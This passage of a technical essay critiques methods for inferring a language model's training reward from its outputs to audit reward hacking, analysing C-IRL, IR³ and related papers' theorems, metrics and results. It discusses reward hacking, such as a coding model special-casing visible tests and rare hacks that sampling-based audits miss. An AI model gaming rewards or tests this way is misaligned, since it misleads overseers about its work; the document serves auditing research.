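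Skalse and colleagues also studied rewards inferred in one environment and used in another. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the two environments, the inferred reward for that action can take any value in the new one. This theorem doesn't apply to single-turn text generation, where adding a token to a text works the same way everywhere, but it does apply to a model that runs commands on a computer, because a command's outcome may vary. They also warn that when the new situations have little in common with the old ones, the inferred reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. This simpler warning covers both cases.

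These theorems take the relation between reward and behaviour as given. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore its reward and always produce the same behaviour. The agent's behaviour alone therefore puts no restriction on its reward.

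Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out useless ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann found to be among the simplest. They measured the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One useless pair combines a reward of zero with the planner that ignores rewards. Another combines a perfectly greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any pair also gives a new pair of about the same complexity, as the last row of the table above illustrates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that a sensible account of a human is much more complicated than any of these, since it would have to specify every bias and its strength. Choosing a sensible pair requires beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly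 rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and no observation can supply them.

The theorem holds for single-turn responses, but it is less of a problem for C-IRL than for the study of people. Nobody designed the human planner, whereas a language model's developers wrote its training algorithm and know that it raised scores and included a KL penalty. The developers therefore largely know the planner, but an outside auditor who has only samples has to make assumptions about it without being able to check them.

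Even a planner that is nearly right may lead to the wrong reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give necessary and sufficient conditions for how far behaviour can depart from three standard models (perfect optimality and two versions of the exponential rule) before the inferred reward goes wrong. Earlier that year, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they concluded that very mild departures can cause very large errors. They were concerned with human behaviour, and some of the difficulties of modelling people disappear for single-turn responses. For instance, how an agent discounts the future doesn't matter when there is only one step.

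The inferred reward is still sensitive to small changes in behaviour. Suppose the baseline gives a certain response once in a million attempts. The log-ratio is 0 if the trained model gives it equally often, and 4.6 if the trained model gives it once in 10,000 attempts. These two trained models differ in about one response in 10,000, but the inferred rewards differ by more than four times the largest gap in the three-response example. Early stopping, a changing β or an extra round of training on example answers could each cause a shift of that size.

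### Why a perfect reconstruction keeps the flaws

Even if none of this goes wrong and C-IRL returns the proxy reward exactly, nothing in the result marks the proxy's errors as errors.

Suppose two companies start from the same baseline. One is building a tutor for beginners, who learn more when an answer restates the question and spells out its caveats. Its annotators know this and prefer padded answers. The other is building an assistant for engineers, who want only the answer, but its annotators are in a hurry and prefer padded answers because they take length as a sign of care. Both reward models give 1.0 to a short correct answer and 1.5 to a padded one, and both companies train with the same β.

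The two trained models are identical, so their samples follow the same distribution and their log-ratios match, as do any rewards or features an auditor extracts from them. Yet padding is a real benefit that the model has correctly learned in the first company, and reward hacking in the second. This difference comes entirely from the intended reward, which does not appear in the formula for π_E, so no analysis of the responses alone can distinguish the two cases.

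Even obvious flaws take outside knowledge to recognise. In the three-response example, the proxy prefers a padded wrong answer to a short correct one, which no company would want. Somebody had to check which answer was wrong and decide that correctness matters more than length. C-IRL receives only the text, without either of those judgements.

IR³ brings in this knowledge through labelled examples of hacked responses, so its results depend heavily on those labels. If the tutoring company borrowed the engineering company's labels, the method would flag a real benefit as a hack, and the repair step would train it away. An auditor could supply the missing judgement in other ways, such as by showing people pairs of answers that differ only in padding and asking whether the longer one is better for its intended readers. The auditor can use the reconstructed reward to choose which pairs to show.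 This can narrow a vague worry about thousands of responses to a specific question about length, but someone who knows what the product is for still has to answer it.

### Whether the model is optimising the reward

A good fit is no evidence that the fitted reward corresponds to something inside the model, such as a goal it pursues, although Beigi and colleagues describe their aim as finding the objective that a model "has actually internalized". Given a baseline and any second model that can produce the same responses, we can define the reward R̂ as the log-ratio of the second model's probabilities to the baseline's. Multiplying the baseline's probabilities by exp(R̂) then gives the second model exactly, with Z(x) equal to 1. Every such model is therefore the optimum of KL-penalised training on some reward, however it was produced.

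The second model can even have the same weights as the first. Software that runs a language model usually has a temperature setting, and lowering it makes likely outputs likelier. In the three-response example, setting the temperature to 0.5 squares the baseline probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Given samples from before and after the change, C-IRL would infer a reward that is 0.51 higher for the short correct answer than for the padded correct one, and 0.92 higher than for the padded wrong one. The short correct answer gained only because it was already the most common, but an auditor might conclude that the developers had trained the model to be brief and accurate.

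This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's second useless explanation, in which the reward restates what the agent does. Training on example answers, merging two models or compressing a model would also produce a log-ratio, and C-IRL would fit a reward to it just as easily.

Defenders of the method can reply that an auditor only needs to know which reward the model acts as if it were maximising. Economists who use revealed preferences summarise a shopper's choices with a utility function without claiming that the shopper calculates one. Beigi and colleagues take a similar view, saying that they don't need the exact training reward. If the trained model behaves as though longer answers earned more reward, a developer who wants shorter answers has learned something useful, whatever the network computes internally.

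The reply works for describing what changed between two models on the kinds of prompt the auditor sampled, but it is weaker for predicting behaviour elsewhere. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using an inferred reward to imitate an agent, where the agent's true intentions don't matter, and using it to understand the agent's motives, where they do. An audit often needs something closer to the second. For example, a coding model might special-case the inputs it finds in visible test files. A reward for passing tests by any means would explain this, and so would a reward for one particular trick with one particular file format. Both rewards fit every sampled response, but they predict different behaviour when the tests are hidden. The auditor can only find out what the model will do by sampling in those conditions. If a reward with a few features also predicted the log-ratios there, it would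 be better evidence of something like a general aim, since an arbitrary pair of models need not have such a simple description.

### Large gaps and flat losses

The results so far assume unlimited data. With a real sample, C-IRL has particular trouble measuring large rewards. Take a candidate set in which four baseline responses have a score of 0 and the trained model's response has a score of s. The loss is

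log(1 + 4 · exp(−s)).

At s = 0 the loss is 1.61. At s = 10 it is about 0.00018, and at s = 15 about 0.0000012. If the correct score is 15 and the network assigns 10, correcting the error would reduce the loss by less than 0.0002. The gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes the score upwards, is about 4,400 times smaller at s = 10 than at s = 0.

The data also contain very little information about such a difference. The auditor can tell a score of 10 from a score of 15 only by how often a response of that kind turns out to have come from the baseline. If it appears in 500 candidate sets, the expected number of times it came from the baseline is 0.09 for a score of 10 and 0.0006 for a score of 15, so the auditor will almost certainly see no such cases with either score. The game also doesn't compare two such responses directly, because each set contains only one response from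 the trained model and the baseline hardly ever writes the other.

Research on density ratios has documented the same difficulty. A density ratio is the probability of a text or image under one distribution divided by its probability under another. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), Rhodes and colleagues call the difficulty the density chasm. They found that training a classifier to estimate the ratio typically works well when the KL divergence between the distributions is below about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms), but is often severely inaccurate when the divergence is large. In a one-dimensional toy problem, where their model could represent the correct answer, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates the cause with two ten-dimensional bell curves. The more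 their widths differ, the flatter the loss is around the correct answer.

Beigi and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.0458 between a baseline and its trained model but do not say whether the figure is per response or per token, so it is unclear how close their models come to this range. If the figure is per response, the two models are almost identical, and the difficulty would be too little signal. If it is per token, the divergence would be about 9 nats for a 200-token response and 23 nats for a 500-token response.

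Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to build a chain of intermediate distributions, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. The method needs only samples from the intermediate distributions. Copies of a language model saved during training would be a natural choice for these distributions, but an outside auditor seldom has them. A developer who has them also has the weights, and can calculate the log-ratio exactly. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes a different approach, from 2021, that keeps the two original distributions but changes the loss and the size of the training steps. That approach was developed for exponential families, so it would suit a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features better than a fully trainable network.

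A flat loss is less of a problem for finding hacks than for measuring them. A network that gives 10 to a response the proxy scores at 15 still ranks it far above ordinary answers. But if the proxy gives one exploit 15 and another 10, the reconstruction may not show which one the proxy rewards more.

### Hacks that never appear in the sample

Rare hacks pose a simpler problem. If a trained model hacks in one response out of 100,000, the chance that a sample of 50,000 contains no hack at all is

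(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.61.

A dataset of IR³'s default size, 50,000 sets with one trained response each, would therefore probably contain no examples of the behaviour. An auditor would need about 300,000 responses from the trained model to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and millions to collect enough examples for a network to learn from. Extra baseline responses would not help. A service that answers ten million requests a day would still produce about 100 of these hacks daily.

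Choosing the right prompts can help much more than collecting more responses. Suppose the model hacks only on programming tasks, in one response out of 1,000, and programming tasks make up 1 per cent of the prompts. The overall rate is again one in 100,000. If the auditor suspects programming tasks and collects all her 50,000 responses from them, she can expect about 50 hacks. Here too, the method depends on somebody having an idea of what to look for.

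Some flaws in the proxy affect only responses that are too rare to find by sampling. If the baseline would give a certain response once in a trillion attempts, and the proxy values it at 10β more than typical responses, even a fully trained model would give it only about twice in 100 million. An auditor with both sets of weights could write such a response herself and calculate its log-ratio. But reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the responses it samples during training, and this one would almost certainly never have been sampled. Its log-ratio would therefore reflect how the model generalised from other responses, not the reward the proxy would have given it. An audit of behaviour can find flaws that the model has already learned to exploit, but it can easily miss those the model would learn to exploit with longer training or a weaker KL penalty.

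## Experiments that try to recover a known training reward

Researchers can check an inferred reward directly only if they know the reward used in training, so they choose a proxy reward and train a baseline model on it. An inference method then fits a reconstructed reward to responses from the baseline and the trained model, without access to the proxy. Finally, the researchers measure how well the reconstructed reward agrees with the proxy.

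Three papers from one group at Imperial College London use toxicity classifiers as the main proxy, so the model earns reward for inoffensive text. Beigi and colleagues use five reward models of the kind developers use to train chatbots.

### How to score a reconstruction

One way to compare the recovered reward with the training reward is to rank a set of responses by each and correlate the ranks. The result, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if the two orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It ignores the sizes of the gaps between scores. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and is 1 only if one reward is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

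AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two labelled groups. For example, if the groups are harmless and toxic sentences, it is the chance that a random harmless sentence scores higher than a random toxic one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

A third measure comes from *STARC* (2023), a framework for quantifying differences between reward functions. In the version that Patel and colleagues describe in their main text, each reward's scores r₁, r₂, … are first standardised:

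s_i = (r_i − r̄) / Σ_j |r_j − r̄|, where r̄ is the average score.

The distance is the sum of |ŝ_i − s*_i| over all responses, where ŝ comes from the reconstruction and s* from the proxy. It is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale and offset, and 2 if one is the reverse of the other. For scores that follow bell curves, two unrelated rewards are about 1.4 apart. (The paper's appendix defines the distance differently, as a mean squared error after the best rescaling, so it is not certain which formula produced the results.)

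These measures can disagree badly. In the earlier three-response example, the proxy gave 1.0 to the short correct answer, 1.5 to the padded correct one and 1.2 to the padded wrong one. Here is how four possible reconstructions would do:

| Reconstruction | Scores, in the same order | Rank correlation with proxy | STARC distance from proxy | AUROC for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact log-ratios | −0.48, 0.52, −0.08 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
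| Right order, wrong gaps | 0, 10, 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Detects only padding | 0, 1, 1 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Detects only correctness | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.38 | 1.00 |

The last reconstruction separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, even though it is unrelated to the proxy. The exact reconstruction does no better than chance at that task, because the proxy scores a padded wrong answer above a short correct one. Accuracy on human labels is therefore a poor test of recovery when the proxy has flaws, which is the case that matters to an auditor.

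### Recovering the reward or just learning about toxicity

Joselowitz and colleagues started with a task simple enough to check by hand. They trained Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, to end short sentences with either a toxic or a harmless adjective. Then they ran reinforcement learning with a reward of about 0.5 for a harmless adjective, −0.5 for a toxic one and 0 for a word on neither list, adding random noise of up to 0.2 to the scores of listed adjectives. In 500 completions, toxic adjectives fell from 151 to 0, and harmless ones rose from 217 to 499.

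The reward they inferred from these outputs had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Its Kendall correlation, the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered incorrectly, was 0.40. If they compared it with the noisy scores, 0.40 is better than it looks, because noise decides the order within each list and even someone who knew both lists would get only about 0.5.

The trained model also used 31 different harmless adjectives, compared with the baseline's 50, although the reward treated them all alike. In this small example, training changed the model in a way that the reward doesn't explain, and the log-ratios would credit the adjectives it still used with extra reward.

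The main experiment used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with a toxicity classifier's score, sign reversed, as the proxy. Joselowitz and colleagues froze the language model and fitted a linear layer to its hidden representation. The resulting rewards classified held-out comments as toxic or harmless with 84.15 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger, slightly better than the proxy.

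This probably does not count as recovery. The paper defines its method as comparing the trained model's responses with the baseline's, but it describes fitting the reward to 750 toxic and 750 harmless sentences from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people have labelled for toxicity. The harmless comments apparently stand in for the output of a perfectly trained model, and the toxic ones for the baseline's. If so, anyone could fit the same reward without sampling from the trained model, and the result is an ordinary toxicity classifier.

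Higher accuracy than the proxy's is also a sign of imperfect recovery, because a perfect copy would make all the proxy's mistakes and have the same accuracy. On the test set, the smaller model's reward correctly flagged toxic comments that the proxy had missed in 8 per cent of cases. This would help a moderator, but an auditor trying to find the proxy's mistakes needs a recovered reward that reproduces them.

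Some of the paper's tests suggest that the proxy and inferred rewards are quite different functions. The proxy scored a polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia page at 5.21 and a paraphrase of it at 5.28, but the inferred reward fell from 14.29 to 6.62 for the smaller model and from 18.28 to 7.75 for the larger. The smaller model's drop is about three-quarters of the average gap between harmless and toxic comments. In another test, removing an insult from a comment raised the proxy's score from 1.28 to 4.13 but the smaller model's inferred reward only from 1.37 to 1.39.

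The headline accuracy of 84 per cent also does not match the figures in the appendix, where the 70M reward correctly classified 50 per cent of toxic test comments and 99.2 per cent of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, that is an accuracy of about 75 per cent. The figures may come from different checkpoints, since the fit produced 60 of them.

A failed training run is more informative about recovery. Joselowitz and colleagues also applied the method to text from models whose reinforcement learning had barely changed how toxic they were. For the smaller model, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and the average rewards for toxic and harmless comments were almost equal, at 407 and 406. A method that infers rewards from behaviour should find nothing when behaviour has changed so little.

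### Better classification, worse recovery

In a more direct test, Patel and colleagues trained four models with 135 to 410 million parameters against a published toxicity classifier. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of continuations, one from the baseline and one from the trained model, using prompts likely to provoke toxic text. They measured the STARC distance between the reward they fitted and the classifier's scores.

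Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning computes a reward as the sum of two parts. The first learns from every pair, while the second learns only from failures and must meet a stricter requirement on them. One version finds failures from the fitted reward's margins. It starts with the 20 per cent of pairs where the trained model's response scores lowest relative to the baseline's, and reduces that share to zero over 100 rounds. The other version uses toxicity labels to find texts that the reward misclassifies.

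The results for Pythia-410M were:

| Method | Source of failures | F1 | AUROC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | None | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | None | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin | Labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy | Labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin | Own margins | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
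| Failure-aware, maximum entropy | Own margins | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier, in the last row, is further from the proxy than either of the plain methods. The only versions that came closer than the plain methods relied on labels, which an auditor who doesn't know the reward may not have. In the table, a version that uses labels has the lowest STARC distance, 11 per cent below that of plain maximum entropy. The paper's text wrongly attributes the lowest distance, and an improvement of up to 24 per cent, to the version that uses its own margins. If the scores roughly followed bell curves, the distance of 0.709 would correspond to a correlation with the proxy of about 0.75, and 0.822 to about 0.66.

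A likely reason is that when both continuations are harmless, chance largely decides which one the proxy scores higher, so many failures are not errors. A method that requires the trained model's continuation to score clearly higher has to find some difference between the two, and this distorts the gaps. Pushing the scores apart can still help separate obviously toxic text from obviously harmless text. Patel and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When few pairs contrasted a toxic continuation with a harmless one, their method did about as well as the standard ones or slightly worse, but it improved faster than they did as the researchers increased the share of such pairs.

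Their theorem about shrinking the set of admissible rewards doesn't rule this out, because a pair in which the trained model gave the worse response can exclude the proxy itself. The smaller set can also lie further from the truth. Suppose an unknown weight could be anywhere from 0 to 10 and is really 2. A mistaken constraint that it must be at least 5 halves the range, but moves the midpoint from 5 to 7.5 and excludes the true value. Patel and colleagues claim in the main text that the distance to the true reward cannot increase, but their proof in the appendix covers only measures of the set's size, such as its diameter and volume.

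In the maximum-margin version of the proof, requiring a larger margin rules out less than it seems to, because the proof uses linear rewards and doubling a linear reward doubles every margin. Any reward that achieves a margin of 1 on all pairs achieves a margin of 2 after doubling, so the set of rewards with a margin of 2 contains a rescaled copy of every reward with a margin of 1. An auditor who doesn't know β can't determine the reward's scale, so the stricter constraint doesn't help her narrow down the possible rewards.

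### Estimating a range of rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features taken from the language model's own representation of the text. The distribution for each weight starts as a wide bell curve centred on zero. The method then updates these distributions using pairs of responses, assuming that the trained model's response y⁺ is preferred to the other response y⁻ with probability σ(α · (R(y⁺) − R(y⁻))), where α is a fixed constant. It processes the pairs in five rounds, starting each later round from the previous round's result.

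They ran this on models up to Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. On toxicity, the AUROC for single texts was 0.83 with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.92 with Llama-3.1-8B. With a reward model for helpfulness, which is closer to what chatbot developers use, the AUROC was 0.70 for both sizes. This gap suggests that success with toxicity, which often shows in single words, may not carry over to subtler rewards.

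The recovered reward scored the trained model's response higher in 73 to 77 per cent of pairs, depending on the task and model. This figure is hard to interpret because the proxy itself would not always score that response higher. The calibration figures are also puzzling. On toxicity with the smaller model, the recovered reward ranked about 25 per cent of pairs wrongly, and each of those pairs adds at least 0.25 to the total squared error of the predicted probabilities. The average squared error should therefore be at least 0.062, but the paper reports 0.053. The paper mentions rescaling the probabilities, which may explain the difference.

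Bou and colleagues put most weight on the finding that the distribution tightened in every round, which they take as evidence that the data were resolving the ambiguity. But their model guarantees this. At the optimum of their approximation, the spread σ_j of the weight on feature j satisfies

1/σ_j² (new) = 1/σ_j² (old) + average of Σ α² · p(1 − p) · (Δφ_j)²,

where the sum runs over the pairs in the round, p is the predicted probability for a pair and Δφ_j is the difference between its two responses in feature j. Nothing in the added term can be negative, so the distribution would tighten even if a coin toss had decided which response to call the trained model's. They suggest that a widening distribution would reveal conflicting data, but a correct fit cannot widen.

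The distribution also assumes that the proxy can be written as a weighted sum of these features. If the proxy rewards something that the features don't capture, more data will narrow the distribution around the wrong answer.

The uncertainty estimates can help an auditor spot unfamiliar text. The variance of a text's reward is Σ σ_j² · φ_j², which grows as the text's features move away from their average in the training data. The paper reports a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a standard measure of distance from the training data, though this is less impressive given that both are sums of squared features. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords, the variance separated the outputs containing them from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.63 to 0.70 for the average reward.

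### Recovering general reward models

Beigi and colleagues ran the experiments most relevant to chatbots. They trained their baseline model, Llama-2-7B, separately on five reward models. They then used C-IRL to reconstruct the reward from each trained model and compared the result with the original reward. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

| Proxy reward | Spearman | Pearson | Pairwise agreement | Top-10% agreement |
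|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 0.91 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The paper's introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration, but only one of the five Spearman correlations in the table is that high, and the lowest is 0.81. These are still strong results for a method that does not use the proxy's scores. If they are reliable, C-IRL can recover much of a complex reward from text alone.

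It is less clear how much these reconstructions would help an auditor. Suppose a proxy's score is the sum of a sound part and an uncorrelated flaw, such as credit for length, and the flaw accounts for a fifth of the variance. A reconstruction that captured the sound part perfectly but missed the flaw completely would still have a Pearson correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with the proxy. The reconstruction experiments don't include a direct test for such a flaw, which would vary length while holding quality constant and check whether the proxy and the reconstruction respond equally.

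They also lack a control. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to give high scores to many of the same answers, so a generic reward model might correlate well with any of the five proxies even if it was not inferred from behaviour. Comparing each reconstruction with the four wrong proxies would show how much of the match is specific to the right one.

The paper doesn't say whether the correlations pool responses from different prompts. If they do, they partly reflect reward offsets that depend only on the prompt, which C-IRL cannot learn, and the recovered reward may match the training reward better within each prompt than the table suggests.

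Beigi and colleagues attach particular importance to the last column because hacked responses should score highly. They define it as the overlap between the top tenth of responses under each reward. The reported overlaps are surprisingly high. Ultra-RM's is 93 per cent, but two sets of scores with a joint normal distribution and Ultra-RM's correlation of 0.91 would overlap by only about 70 per cent. Either the reconstruction is far more accurate at the top than elsewhere, although C-IRL has trouble measuring high rewards, or the paper calculates agreement in some other way. It may report the share of all responses that both rewards place on the same side of the top-tenth cutoff. That share would be about 94 per cent for the same distribution, but it would be 82 per cent even for two unrelated rewards, so 93 per cent would be much less reassuring.

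### Retraining on the reconstructed reward

All four papers also train the baseline again on the reconstructed reward and check whether the new model resembles the original trained model. Beigi and colleagues call this forward verification. They argue that a reconstructed reward can match the original well on average and still differ where it matters most for training.

The test can show whether the fitted network estimates the log-ratio well enough to be used as a training reward. Training favours responses with high scores, so it tends to find those that the network scores too high. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the reconstruction equals the proxy, because an accurate log-ratio reproduces the trained model (with β at 1) however that model was produced.

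Bou and colleagues saw this happen when a model hacked the reward they had reconstructed in their first round. The model stopped producing toxic words but also stopped making sense, giving replies such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, the replies were fluent and on topic, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the proxy. Accuracy on pairs gives little warning of such hacking. In a separate comparison, a single-round fit was slightly more accurate than the five-round one (76.0 per cent against 75.2).

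The other toxicity experiments measured success by how often the retrained model wrote toxic text. Patel and colleagues reduced this to about 6 per cent with their method, compared with 9 per cent for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4 per cent for the proxy. Joselowitz and colleagues measured toxic continuations from Pythia-70M at 12.4 per cent before reinforcement learning, 6.7 per cent after training on the proxy and 6.2 per cent after training on the inferred reward. For Pythia-410M, the three figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. Training on the proxy had hardly affected the larger model, so there was little effect for the inferred reward to reproduce. Training on any decent toxicity classifier would also lower these rates, whether or not the classifier resembled the proxy.

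Beigi and colleagues used broader measures. When GPT-4 chose between responses from the retrained and original trained models, the retrained model won 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of the time. In the introduction, they describe this as within 2 points of 50, which is true for three of the five proxies. The two models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics differed by at most 0.6 points. The win rate could be near 50 per cent even if the models had different faults, as long as GPT-4 gave those faults equal weight.

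They then compared C-IRL with two simpler ways of reproducing the trained model. One was imitation, which trains the baseline directly on the trained model's responses. The other was DPO with the trained model's responses as the preferred ones.

| Model | KL divergence from trained model | Proxy reward | Win rate against trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
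| C-IRL, then reinforcement learning | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Trained model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

DPO came closest on all three measures. This is to be expected, because C-IRL and DPO minimise the same kind of loss when there is one baseline response per prompt, but DPO uses the language model's own log-ratio as the reward, so it needs neither a separate reward network nor a second round of reinforcement learning. The difference between the two rows is therefore roughly how much worse the results get when the method learns a separate reward that an auditor can analyse.

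The proxy reward was 2.15 for the baseline and 4.55 for the trained model, a gain of 2.40. C-IRL recovered 2.26 of that gain, or 94 per cent. Elsewhere the paper reports 96 to 99 per cent. Dividing the shortfall by the trained model's whole score, instead of by the gain, gives roughly that range for every proxy except ArmoRM. But the zero point of a reward model is usually arbitrary, so only the gain is meaningful.

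This table also helps to settle whether the KL figures are per response or per token. Suppose that 0.0458 were the divergence between whole responses. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event could then differ between the baseline and the trained model by at most

√(0.0458/2) ≈ 0.151.

The trained model wins half of its contests against itself. If the figure were not an average per token, replacing one side with the baseline could change that rate by at most 15.1 points, so the baseline would win at least about 35 per cent of contests. It won 18.2 per cent, so the figure must be an average per token.

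By this measure, the retrained model is still some way from matching the original trained model, although GPT-4 may rate the two equally. Its divergence of 0.024 nats per token is about half the baseline's and adds up to 4.8 nats over 200 tokens. For a response written by the retrained model, the two models' probabilities would typically give odds of about 120 to 1 that it, rather than the original, wrote the response.

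The imitation row is odd because imitation removed only 3 per cent of the baseline's divergence but recovered 68 per cent of the gain in reward and doubled the win rate. Training directly on the trained model's responses should bring the two distributions together, so either this run went badly or the KL estimates are unreliable. The direction of the KL measurement may partly explain the mismatch, since imitation minimises KL(π_E ‖ π) and the table gives KL(π ‖ π_E).

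C-IRL estimates R*/β, but Beigi and colleagues say they retrained with the original settings and don't mention rescaling the reward. If β was below 1, the new model should have earned a higher proxy reward than the original, but it earned slightly less. An unreported normalisation of the reward, a limited number of training steps or underestimated gaps could each explain this.

### How much data and capacity the fit needs

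Beigi and colleagues also varied the main settings of C-IRL one at a time. The results with the default settings match those for Ultra-RM, so these tests probably used only that proxy.

The number of baseline responses per prompt made little difference. The Spearman correlation was 0.86 with one response, 0.89 with four (the default) and 0.90 with sixteen, which took almost four times as long to train as the default. The improvement in pairwise agreement from four to sixteen is given as 2.4 per cent in the text, but the table shows a rise only from 87.8 to 88.2. An auditor with limited compute could reasonably use a single baseline response and train on more prompts instead.

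The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 contrastive pairs to 0.84 with 10,000 and 0.89 with 50,000, but did not change with 100,000. A larger reward network also raised the correlation, from 0.78 at 24 million parameters to 0.89 at 98 million, with no further gain at 210 million. Changing the language model from Llama-2-7B to Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B made almost no difference.

Several of the KL divergences reported for these runs are ten times larger in one place than in another. The default run, for example, has a divergence of 0.021 in one table and 0.21 in another. If the smaller values are right, the models retrained with the weakest settings ended up 0.058 (a reward from 5,000 pairs) and 0.052 (the smallest reward network) from the trained model, while the untouched baseline was 0.0458 away. Assuming that the paper measured all these divergences in the same direction, training on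 a reconstructed reward with a rank correlation of nearly 0.8 left the model further from its target than the baseline was.

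## Splitting the reward into features and testing them as a hack detector

C-IRL produces a neural network that scores responses but doesn't explain the scores. Beigi and colleagues break the score down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the reward network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They then use labelled hacks to find suspicious features and test whether those features can identify hacked responses.

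### How the score becomes a sum

The reward network's last hidden layer summarises the prompt and response as a vector h of d numbers. The final layer is linear, so the score is w·h + b, where w is a fixed vector of weights and b is a constant. This already splits the score into d terms plus a constant, but the individual numbers in h seldom mean anything because networks tend to spread each concept over many of them.

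The autoencoder has M features, where M is much larger than d. Its encoder gives each feature an activation:

f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc), k).

W_enc is a learned matrix, and b_dec and b_enc are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the values after ReLU are 3.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, only the first two features stay active. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

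ĥ = Σ_i f_i · d_i + b_dec,

where d_i is the direction in the hidden layer that belongs to feature i. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (w·h − w·ĥ)².

The first term penalises every error in the rebuilt vector. The second adds a penalty for errors that change the score, so that the dictionary does not mostly represent details that hardly affect the reward, such as the subject of a text.

Putting ĥ into the linear layer gives

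w·ĥ + b = Σ_i ω_i f_i + C, with ω_i = w·d_i and C = w·b_dec + b.

Beigi and colleagues call this sum the reward scorecard. Each feature has a fixed weight ω_i and contributes ω_i f_i to a response's reward. Suppose h has two dimensions and w is (2, −1). A padding feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has a weight of 0.4, and a correctness feature with direction (0.8, −0.6) has a weight of 2.2. If their activations are 3.0 and 0.5 and C is 0.5, the score is 1.2 + 1.1 + 0.5 = 2.8. With a nonlinear final layer, the effect of padding could depend on which other features were active, so the padding feature would have no fixed weight.

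The paper does not give M, k or λ, or report how closely the scorecard matches the reward network's scores. Even a perfect match would leave the split uncertain, since the loss measures only the total, not how it is divided among the features. For example, one dictionary might have separate features for padding and hedging, while another might have a single feature for answers that do both.

### Flagging features with labelled hacks

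To find the features behind a particular kind of hacking, Beigi and colleagues take the 100 to 500 labelled hacks and compute each feature's average contribution to their reward, H̄_i. A high average is not enough, because a feature for general helpfulness would contribute a lot to almost any good response. They therefore compare it with the feature's contributions on the responses used to train the autoencoder, which have mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i:

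H_i = (H̄_i − μ_i) / (σ_i + ε).

The constant ε prevents division by zero. The method flags a feature if H̄_i is positive and the hacking index, H_i, is above 2. For example, a feature that contributes 0.9 on hacks, against a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, has an index of 2.3 and is flagged. A feature that contributes 1.5 on hacks, against a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has an index of 0.2 and is not flagged, although it adds more to the hacked responses' reward.

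The index behaves oddly for rare features. Consider a feature that either is inactive or contributes a fixed amount, and is active in a share p of ordinary responses and a share q of hacks. The fixed amount cancels, leaving

H = (q − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

The smaller p is, the smaller the standard deviation, and the fewer hacks need to contain the feature:

| Share of ordinary responses with the feature | Share of hacks needed for a flag |
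|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 20.9% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 20% or more | Impossible |

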